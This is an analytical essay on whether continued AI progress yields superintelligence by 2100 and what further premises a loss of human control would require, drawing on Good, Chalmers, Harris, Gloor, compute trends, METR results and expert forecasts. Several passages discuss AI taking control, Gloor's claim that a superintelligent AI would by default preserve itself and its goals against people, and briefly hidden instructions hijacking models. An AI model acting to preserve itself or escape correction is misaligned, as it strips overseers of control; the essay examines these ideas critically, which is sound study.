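# Whether Continued AI Progress Leads to Superintelligence by 2100, and Whether That Means AI Beyond Human Control

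## The argument, its conclusion and its terms

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at nearly every kind of mental work. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed it since the early 1950s. Many of them expect that continued progress in AI research would be enough to produce it, and many also expect that people could not control it. However, the usual reasons for expecting superintelligence are not by themselves reasons to expect a loss of control.

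With the year 2100 as its horizon and the people of 2016 as its standard of comparison, the argument from continued progress has four steps:

1. AI research keeps making progress.
2. Nothing stops the ability of AI systems at the human level.
3. Enough time remains before 2100 for progress to carry AI far past that level.
4. Therefore, by 2100, AI will far exceed the people of 2016 at virtually all cognitive tasks.

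Anyone who grants steps 1 to 3 has to grant step 4. The argument fails without the step about time, because progress can continue forever without ever passing a certain level. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers a series in which one generation of AI improves by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. Ability in this series keeps improving but never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting point. The argument therefore requires a certain amount of progress by a certain date.

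The argument's conclusion also depends on the baseline, meaning the humans the AI is compared with. A baseline specifies which people, in which year, whether alone or in groups, and with which tools. A fixed baseline uses people in one stated year, while a moving baseline uses the people alive at the same time as the AI, with the tools they have then. Step 4 has a fixed baseline of 2016, so an AI that fits that step would be superintelligent relative to people in that year.

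### The premises that a loss of control requires

Many writers go further and conclude that people could not correct, restrain or stop the AI of 2100. An AI so much more capable than the people of its own time would be an ASI beyond human control. Steps 1 to 4 do not establish that any such system will exist. To get there, one has to add at least three premises:

5. People have not advanced comparably by 2100, so that the AI far exceeds them too.
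6. A large lead in ability brings power over those who lack it.
7. The AI acts against human wishes.

Step 4 compares the machines of 2100 with the people of 2016. Engineers in 2016 had computers and could calculate far more than engineers in 1932, 84 years earlier, but they had no such advantage over one another. Whether the people of 2100 fall behind their machines depends on what those people can do with the tools they have, including AI.

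The link between ability and power depends on circumstances. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, notes that human civilization dominates lions, but a single person among a pack of lions, with no materials for building anything, will die there. The FAQ answers that a superintelligence would be better placed than that person because it would have the whole of human civilization to exploit. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the AI's situation and needs a separate defense.

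People can keep control of a machine either because it cannot resist their wishes or because it does not resist them. Premise 7 rules out the case where a machine far outclasses its operators but remains under their control because it still lets them correct it.

### From Turing to 2016

No single person originated the argument. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea of artificial superintelligence back "at least" to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965 and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1951, and Chalmers points to a science fiction story from 1932. Turing considered both conclusions. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and, within a few sentences, that he expected them to take control. In the remarks that Wilks quotes, Turing also imagined people keeping the machines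 subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but he thought that even then humanity should feel greatly humbled.

The best-known form of the argument comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement, where AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research.

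Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people can make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed about machines of ordinary human intelligence, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. This is an early defence of step 2, but a weak one, because Good gave no calculation to support his cost estimate.

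Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the sentence often leave out the proviso. A Gizmodo article complains about this, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. Good treated control as a further condition, which a machine's ability does not settle. He still wanted the machine built, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership. He expected an ultraintelligent machine too soon. According to a passage in organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

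Chalmers turned this reasoning into an explicit argument. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

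He gives two main reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which engineers will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible because, as he notes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the algorithm or extend the training.

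The step from AI+ to AI++ expresses Good's intelligence explosion mathematically. Suppose that people can build a system δ times as capable as themselves at designing AI, where δ is greater than 1, and that each system can build a successor at least δ times as capable as itself. After n generations, capability is at least δⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase then takes log 100 / log δ generations, which comes to 49 if every generation is 10 percent better than the last. The calculation assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He finds the thesis plausible but considers diminishing returns, such as gains that halve with each generation, perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to it.

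The argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only a capacity that amplifies itself, and Chalmers suggests programming ability. Other abilities will then explode only to the extent that they rise with that capacity. His examples are the abilities to do science, create weapons and take over the world, and he considers the strength of each correlation a substantive open question. This matters for premise 6, because programming ability could run away without a similar improvement in everything that gives one party power over another.

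Chalmers qualifies every step with the phrase "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. Examples include disasters, resource shortages, lack of interest in continuing, and deliberate prevention. He keeps the definition narrow because "superintelligence will come unless something prevents it" would be nearly empty. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to proceed. Someone who expects a lasting ban on advanced AI can accept nearly all of his reasoning and still reject step 1.

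His time frames are also too loose for step 3. He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each of the two moves after that. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", which leaves superintelligence by then less certain still. His numbered argument ends with the existence of AI++. He discusses afterwards how people would fare alongside it, in terms of what the machines value and what constraints their makers impose.

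The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris brought the argument to a much larger public in a talk at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, Harris (2016) said that anyone who doubts superintelligence must find fault with one of three assumptions: intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems; people will continue to improve their intelligent machines; and humans do not stand at or near the peak of possible intelligence. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, presents these as grounds for thinking superintelligent AI is inevitable. They do not establish that such AI would be beyond human control.

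Harris added that the rate of progress "doesn't matter", because any progress is enough. This is nearly right for a claim with no date, as long as the gains do not shrink toward zero, but it is wrong for a claim about 2100, because all three of his assumptions would hold even if slow progress brought AI to the human level only in 2300. He also dismissed a halt more readily than Chalmers did. He thought that only something on the scale of nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid could stop progress for good, and he left out a decision to stop.

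Harris added further claims to reach the conclusion that humans would lose control. He feared machines so competent that "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own could destroy us", and compared their likely attitude toward people to the way people treat ants on a building site. He also imagined a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but a million times faster. In a week it would do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work, and Harris asked how people could understand such a mind, let alone constrain it. This comparison assumes that people still think at ordinary speed, but Harris also considered whether they might merge with their machines. He replied that building superintelligent AI is probably easier than building it and also developing the neuroscience to join it to a brain, so competitors in a race would build the AI alone. Harris thus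 gave some support for each added premise, though he offered little more than a warning that goals might diverge to show that they would.

Lukas Gloor's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, separates the questions more clearly. He wrote it in November 2016 and updated it in August 2019. Gloor, who cites Harris's talk, expects AI to pass the human level partly because computers don't have the biological limits on size and speed that brains do. He is cautious about dates, putting the chance that machines surpass human intelligence later this century above 15 percent "even under highly conservative assumptions". He then argues separately that a superintelligent AI would by default be indifferent to human well-being and would try to preserve itself and its goals.

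The year 2016 is a natural marker for the fixed baseline because Harris's talk, Gloor's essay and *Superintelligence FAQ* all date from then. It is also a practical choice because people in 2016 did most of their thinking without help from AI. The program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one that March, but according to the FAQ, no AI at the time could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

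### Intelligence, control and superintelligence

Gloor defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and distinguishes it from "brainpower". On his definition, a person with a high IQ score who is badly overconfident or lacks self-control may not be very intelligent overall. Cognitive skill is the narrower ability to do mental tasks such as calculating, remembering, writing or proving theorems. Anyone who defines intelligence by success in achieving goals has already partly assumed that a lead in intelligence brings power. A lead in cognitive skill need not bring power, because a brilliant mind may lack money, allies or access. Step 4 concerns cognitive tasks, so premise 6 still needs its own defence.

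Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, which is roughly what Chalmers calls AI. Gloor's stricter definition requires AGI to perform virtually any task expertly. Control is people's ability to understand, correct, restrict and shut down an AI system. An AI is aligned if it has the aims that its makers or users intend. Alignment and control are separate, since operators might be able to switch off a misaligned AI or unable to switch off a well-meaning one. The physicist Matthew Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, likewise treats intelligence, containment and morality as distinct traits, any of which a machine might have or lack.

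The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, applies it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else does not qualify. The definition concerns capability alone, and most writers on ASI follow him in this. He distinguishes three forms:

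- **Speed superintelligence.** According to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, this is a system that does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. Harris's machine, with its 20,000 years of work in a week, is an example.
- **Collective superintelligence.** Many smaller intellects together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across many general domains, a standard that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* ties to the present. Such a system is best at work that divides into parallel parts, and it improves with more members or better organization, as *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains.
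- **Quality superintelligence.** This is a system at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent in kind, on the definition in EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between humans and other animals, which extra time or extra animals would not close.

By 2026 the word "superintelligence" was also being used more loosely. Companies had used it in names, such as Meta's Superintelligence Labs in 2025. On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would begin calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. That usage covers AI in general, including systems that fall well short of Bostrom's definition.

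## The case that progress takes AI far past 2016 human ability by 2100

Defending step 4 requires showing that minds can be far more capable than human ones, and that progress is fast enough to produce such minds between 2026 and 2100. Biology and computer engineering support the first claim well. The second depends on trends in computing power, tests of AI systems and expert forecasts, which are all harder to interpret.

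### Room above the human level

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor argues that it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if evolution had found the most efficient way to build an intelligent system. Natural selection favors whatever helps an animal leave descendants, which is not always greater intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, and more mothers would have died giving birth to babies with larger heads. Evolution also proceeds by small changes to existing bodies, so it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even if a very different design would work better.

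Gloor compares intelligence with speed and eyesight. A peregrine falcon reaches 240 miles per hour, while the fastest rockets exceed 36,000, and no eagle sees as far as the Hubble telescope. Intelligence lacks the single agreed measure that speed has, and Gloor accepts that it is harder to reproduce. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to treat the best that evolution has produced as a physical limit. Differences among people support the same conclusion. John von Neumann, for example, founded game theory as a mathematical discipline, among many other achievements, with a brain of ordinary size.

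Computers also have specific advantages over brains. Gloor, following Bostrom, points out that they send signals millions of times faster than neurons do and can fill a warehouse. Programmers can also copy software, edit the copies and keep whichever version works best. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, list six advantages that grow as computing power grows:

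| Advantage | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Language models can already read several books in seconds. |
| Processing speed | With more computing power, a system can think faster or follow more lines of thought at once. |
| Memory | A system can work with far more information at one time than a person can, and can memorize large parts of the internet. |
| Substrate independence | A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer. |
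| Lossless copying | Operators can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and can pause and restart the copies. |
| Shared experience | Copies can learn from one another's records, or directly combine the changes that learning makes to their networks. |

The DeepMind report also mentions disadvantages of machines. Brains may need less energy to do the same computing. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that people think in compact abstractions because they can communicate only slowly, and that machines without this bottleneck may never need to develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to pick up human abstractions from human data, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

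Lawrence also objects more generally that small errors in a forecast accumulate and that looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation, so past a certain point extra intelligence may be of little use. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, answers this by reviewing research on human experts. Experts rely on mental representations, which are learned patterns they use to judge what matters in a situation and what is likely to happen next. They develop these through practice with feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very good because they soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out and benefit much less from experience. But some things are too hard for anyone to predict. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that specialists predicted long-term political events no better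 than untrained newspaper readers did.

On shorter-term questions, however, Tetlock's later forecasting tournament showed that most people forecast much less accurately than is possible. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the others, and improved to 0.07 by the end of the second. They predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. One of their main techniques was to break a question into many possible causes and weigh each one. Sotala notes that people can usually mentally simulate only about three causal factors at once, probably because of limited working memory, while computer models handle thousands. He infers that a machine with a larger working memory could forecast better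 still.

Sotala also looks for signs that more intelligence stops helping at the top of the human range. In a 50-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people, differences in ability mattered even within the top 1 percent. The highest quarter of that group were about twice as likely to hold patents as the lowest quarter, and 32 percent of them earned doctorates, compared with 20 percent of the lowest quarter. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns at some point, but he sees no reason for that point to coincide with the limits that the birth canal, the brain's energy supply and the speed of nerve signals place on human intelligence.

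This is a reasonable answer to Lawrence, though it does not cover every kind of task. A superintelligence might be no better than Tetlock's specialists at predicting politics decades ahead. But if no mind can do a task, a machine that fails at it is no worse than people, and the argument requires only that the machine be far better than people at virtually all the tasks that are possible.

Gloor adds that if researchers never find a design as good as the brain, they could turn to whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and reproducing its computations on a computer. This would require powerful hardware, very precise scanning and enough neuroscience to know which details matter. Gloor thinks all three could be available well before 2100, although he calls the estimates crude. An emulated researcher would at first be no smarter than the original, but operators could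 make a hundred copies, run them at many times human speed and return them to a rested state whenever they tired. Such a team would far outperform a similar team from 2016.

According to Gloor, someone who thinks superintelligence will probably never arrive must be confident that ordinary AI research and emulation will both fail. That is a fair point, but the two routes could fail together, because each depends on further progress in hardware. Nobody knows how much computing power emulation needs. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an essay from 2024, gives estimates of the brain's computing power that range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second. Computers passed the low estimate long ago, but the best supercomputers in 2024 managed about 10¹⁸, a ten-billionth of the high estimate.

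### The growth of computing power

A factor of ten billion is also what Genewein and colleagues get when they extend recent trends for a decade. They measure effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. It has grown for three reasons:

- **Hardware.** The computing power that a dollar buys has risen about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
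- **Investment.** Spending on computing hardware has risen about 2.5 times a year for the last decade.
- **Algorithms.** Researchers need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance, which has the same effect as tripling the hardware. Some estimates for recent models are closer to a factor of six.

Multiplying the three annual growth factors gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold annual growth is a factor of 10¹⁰, or ten billion. Companies could then run ten billion copies for each AI system they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

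These rates cannot last until 2100. If companies spent $500 billion on AI hardware in 2026, growth of 2.5 times a year would bring their spending to about $120 trillion in 2032, roughly the output of the world economy. If better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train a model to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train in 2026 would take less than a hundred-millionth of one operation in 2100. Genewein and colleagues do not extend the trend that far. They say that growth of this kind usually slows into an S-shaped curve, and that the current approach to AI might reach its limits by the end of the 2020s.

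However, the argument works even with far slower growth. A quantity that grows by 10 percent a year from 2026 to 2100 ends up more than 1,100 times as large (1.1⁷⁴). At DeepMind's rate, the same increase takes just over three years. A steady growth rate, unlike the shrinking gains in Chalmers's series, matters more than a high one. But the rate still matters, since 3 percent a year until 2100 gives only a ninefold increase.

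A thousandfold increase in effective compute also does not mean that AI becomes a thousand times as capable, because compute is an input to AI research, not a measure of ability. Genewein and colleagues describe two extreme cases. Ability might rise in proportion to effective compute, and so grow exponentially too. Or each further step in ability might take ten times as much compute as the last, so that a thousandfold increase would produce only three steps. They think either case, or anything in between, could be true. Whether three steps would be enough depends on how large a step is, and data about computer chips cannot settle that.

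How well a model predicts text it has not seen in training is a measure that lies between compute and ability. OpenAI has published this measure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 (2022), using a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This counts against the idea that progress was already running out in 2026, though a few months of faster improvement on one company's code do not establish a long-term trend.

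Compute converts more dependably into the amount of work AI can do. Even if investment doesn't grow, Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and algorithms to make a given AI job at least four times cheaper every year. At four times a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Companies could then run enormous numbers of copies of today's best AI, even if nobody built a better one. These copies might together form something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence, though they would be little help with a problem that needs an idea none of them can have.

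### What AI systems can do

Tests of AI systems measure ability more directly. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Its researchers pay skilled professionals to do software tasks, record how long each one takes, and give the same tasks to AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the system is expected to complete half the time. The AI usually works several times faster than the people did.

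Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, when it reached about five hours. In January 2026, she predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

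*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports new results based on longer and more open-ended tasks, and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress had already reached the top of Cotra's range.

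The estimate of the doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the estimates of human time could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Exponential growth in time horizons therefore does not prove that ability is growing exponentially.

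A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can usually check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizon estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. For the same models at 80 percent reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

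If Naam is right, his finding seriously weakens forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two, but it weakens the argument about 2100 much less. A 41-fold gap is a little over five doublings, so AI would close it in about 11 years even if the horizon for real work doubled only every two years. His finding would threaten the longer-term argument only if progress on messy work stopped or slowed so much that doublings took decades.

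AI is still weakest at messy work. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

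Sotala's account of human experts helps explain this pattern. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics because a computer can quickly check each attempt, and in 2026 AI settled several long-open mathematical problems. Nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. People face the same difficulty, so machines will not necessarily always be worse at such work. But the lack of quick checks is the main reason to doubt that rapid progress on some cognitive tasks will carry over to virtually all of them.

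The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects it completes at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of the other leading models in its comparison. That is a large gain in 13 months on work that was not designed for easy grading.

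Even a score of 100 percent would mean only that AI matched freelancers on every project, while step 4 requires AI that is far better than people. The index can show how quickly AI is approaching the level of human professionals. The conclusion that it will go far beyond that level still depends on the arguments about evolution, brains and computers.

### Forecasts

Researchers have also asked experts to forecast dates, mostly for human-level AI, though some of these forecasts assume part of what the argument is meant to prove. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which Gloor cites, the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

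AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is the forecast closest to the 2016 baseline. The resulting paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reports answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance by 2031, a 50 percent chance by 2056 and a 90 percent chance by 2116.

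The answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents asked for the probability by a date 40 years away, instead of the date for a given probability, said 30 percent rather than 50. Others, asked about particular jobs and then about all jobs, gave a median date of 2106, 90 years away, for an even chance of full automation. This makes little sense, since machines that can do every task can also do every job. A difference of 50 years between two versions of nearly the same question is a good reason not to take any single date very seriously.

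AI Impacts also asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence exists machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions". The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 50 percent chance within thirty. If high-level machine intelligence has an even chance of arriving by 2056, and superintelligence has an even chance of following within thirty years, the chance of superintelligence by 2086 is at least one in four. This calculation is rough because medians from different questions do not combine neatly, and because the survey counted machines that were only vastly cheaper as vastly better. The answers suggest that experts in 2016 saw superintelligence before 2100 as a serious possibility but were far from certain of it.

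AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that respondents forecast a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, about a decade earlier than the forecast in the 2016 survey. The date for full automation of all occupations was still 2116.

Two forecasts from 2026 take more recent progress into account. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, published its estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

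| Forecast | Milestone | Answer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | Human-level AI | 50% by 2050 | No major disruption to civilization |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2056 | Nothing about when it arrives |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Superintelligence | 50% within 30 years of the previous milestone | The previous milestone happens |
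| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | Nothing about when it arrives |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | **It arrives this century** |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
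| AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | An outlook without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are not evidence that the milestone will arrive by 2100, because respondents gave them on the assumption that it will. Someone who thought it had only a 30 percent chance of arriving this century could still answer 2050. The milestone also falls short of superintelligence, since AI could beat nine out of ten professionals in every field without being far better than the best of them.

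The AI Futures Project's second milestone, AI that beats the top experts, is closer to superintelligence, which would have to beat them by a wide margin. The group's forecasts changed quickly. Before November, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI would replace the best AI researchers before 2029. The main reason for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That speedup is an early stage of recursive self-improvement, and the forecast depends on it continuing.

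The argument does not need dates as early as these. In 2023, *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* gave even odds of superintelligence by 2032. Soroush Pour, who interviewed its author on a podcast and thought this far too soon, gave even odds by 2088. Both dates are before 2100, though they are 56 years apart.

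## The case that progress will slow or be stopped before then

The case for step 4 depends on growth continuing in some form for another 74 years, and there are three main reasons to doubt that it will. AI companies may run short of data, money or time for experiments. Research may become so difficult that each advance takes far more people than the last. And progress on tasks that a computer can check may not spread to other kinds of work. People might also decide to stop AI research, but step 1 assumes that they do not.

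### Shortages of data, money and experiments

Language models learn largely from human-written text, and they are growing faster than the supply of new text. Genewein and colleagues list this "data wall" first among seven possible bottlenecks and cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. AI can produce as much new text as anyone wants, but models trained repeatedly on their own unimproved output stop improving and can even get worse.

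A better method is to improve the output before training on it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go this way. It used computing power to search for better moves than its first guess, then trained to guess those moves, which made its next search more effective. Companies can do something similar with a language model by letting it think for longer and training it on the best results. Genewein and colleagues think a lack of data may slow progress without stopping it. That seems right for games, code and mathematics, where a program can score the results, but for other work, people have to judge the results before a model can train on them.

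The supply of computing power is still growing quickly, though less quickly than it was. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold in 2023. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

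Leading AI companies are increasing their use of computing power faster than this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Companies can outpace the total supply for a while by taking a larger share of it, since most AI computing power probably goes to other uses. Once they can't increase their share any further, they can keep growing at this rate only if the whole buildout speeds up. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, so a faster buildout would require "dramatic economic changes". In a study commissioned by DeepMind, Epoch AI judged that companies could probably overcome each of the bottlenecks it examined up to 2030, but that covers only the first four of the 74 years to 2100.

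More chips may also bring less benefit than their raw speed suggests, because as models grow, chips can spend more of their time moving data and less of it calculating. Genewein and colleagues warn that this could waste much of the extra hardware. But Epoch AI recently found that capacity for running AI agents grew faster than raw computing capacity, 4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6 times.

These shortages could slow progress a great deal, but the argument needs only a small fraction of today's growth in effective compute.

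The time that physical experiments take is a harder limit to overcome, because money can't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Computers also can't simulate a new organism or the weather precisely enough over long periods to replace observation. An AI might think of a new biological mechanism in seconds and then have to wait months for an experiment to test it. Such delays would slow recursive self-improvement wherever it depends on new hardware. However, human scientists have to wait for the same experiments, so the delays don't help them stay ahead of AI.

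The current approach to AI may also prove inadequate. Genewein and colleagues mention several weaknesses that might require major changes, including false statements presented as fact and instructions hidden in a document that take over a model's behavior. These weaknesses have become less serious with each generation of models. If they prove impossible to fix, researchers will need a new approach, which could take decades to find but could still work by 2100.

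Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, raises the deeper objection that computation alone cannot discover basic new concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to the physical world. Today's models learn the concept of force from human writing. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could work its way to general relativity.

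They are probably right about the model, but no single person in 1600 could have done it either. It took many scientists several centuries and a great many observations, so the example does not distinguish machines from people as clearly as it seems to. Lerchner's general claim also conflicts with the argument from whole brain emulation. If a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, and had cameras and instruments to learn from, it should be able to form new concepts as people do.

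If Lerchner is nevertheless right, the barrier is serious. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AI systems could get around it, but adding more systems would not by itself supply the missing concept. A weaker claim is that current training methods do not teach models to form concepts from raw observation. Fixing that would require different methods and more contact with the physical world, which would delay progress.

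### Declining research productivity

In a 2020 paper, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors compared the rate of progress in various fields with the number of people working on it. They used a simple relationship:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a field grows at a constant rate while its workforce multiplies, each researcher must be contributing less to that growth. The number of transistors on a computer chip, for example, has doubled about every two years since the 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Genewein and colleagues report Bloom's estimate that keeping up this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, which means research productivity has fallen to about an eighteenth of what it was.

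Research productivity in the chip industry has halved roughly every 11 years over a period of about 45 years. If the trend continued, the industry would need more than a hundred times as many researchers in 2100 as it has today to maintain the same pace. Other fields show the same general pattern, and there are not enough people in the world to keep increasing the number of researchers in all of them like this.

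But suppose that the number of researchers never rose again. Transistor counts double five or six times in 11 years, so productivity halves with every 5.4 doublings. If A is the transistor count relative to today's, and g₀ is today's growth rate, the growth rate becomes g₀A^(−β), where β is 1/5.4, or about 0.185. After t years:

A = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

A doubling every two years makes g₀ about 0.35. If that pace held for 74 years, there would be 37 doublings. The formula gives between 13 and 14, which is still an increase of more than ten thousandfold. Even if research became harder three times as fast, there would be about seven doublings.

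Real chips may reach a limit set by the size of atoms first, and nobody knows whether AI research will follow the same curve. The calculation still shows that falling productivity doesn't have to impose a ceiling, although the shrinking gains in Chalmers's series do. In Bloom's pattern, research gets harder only as people make progress, so progress slows but never reaches a limit.

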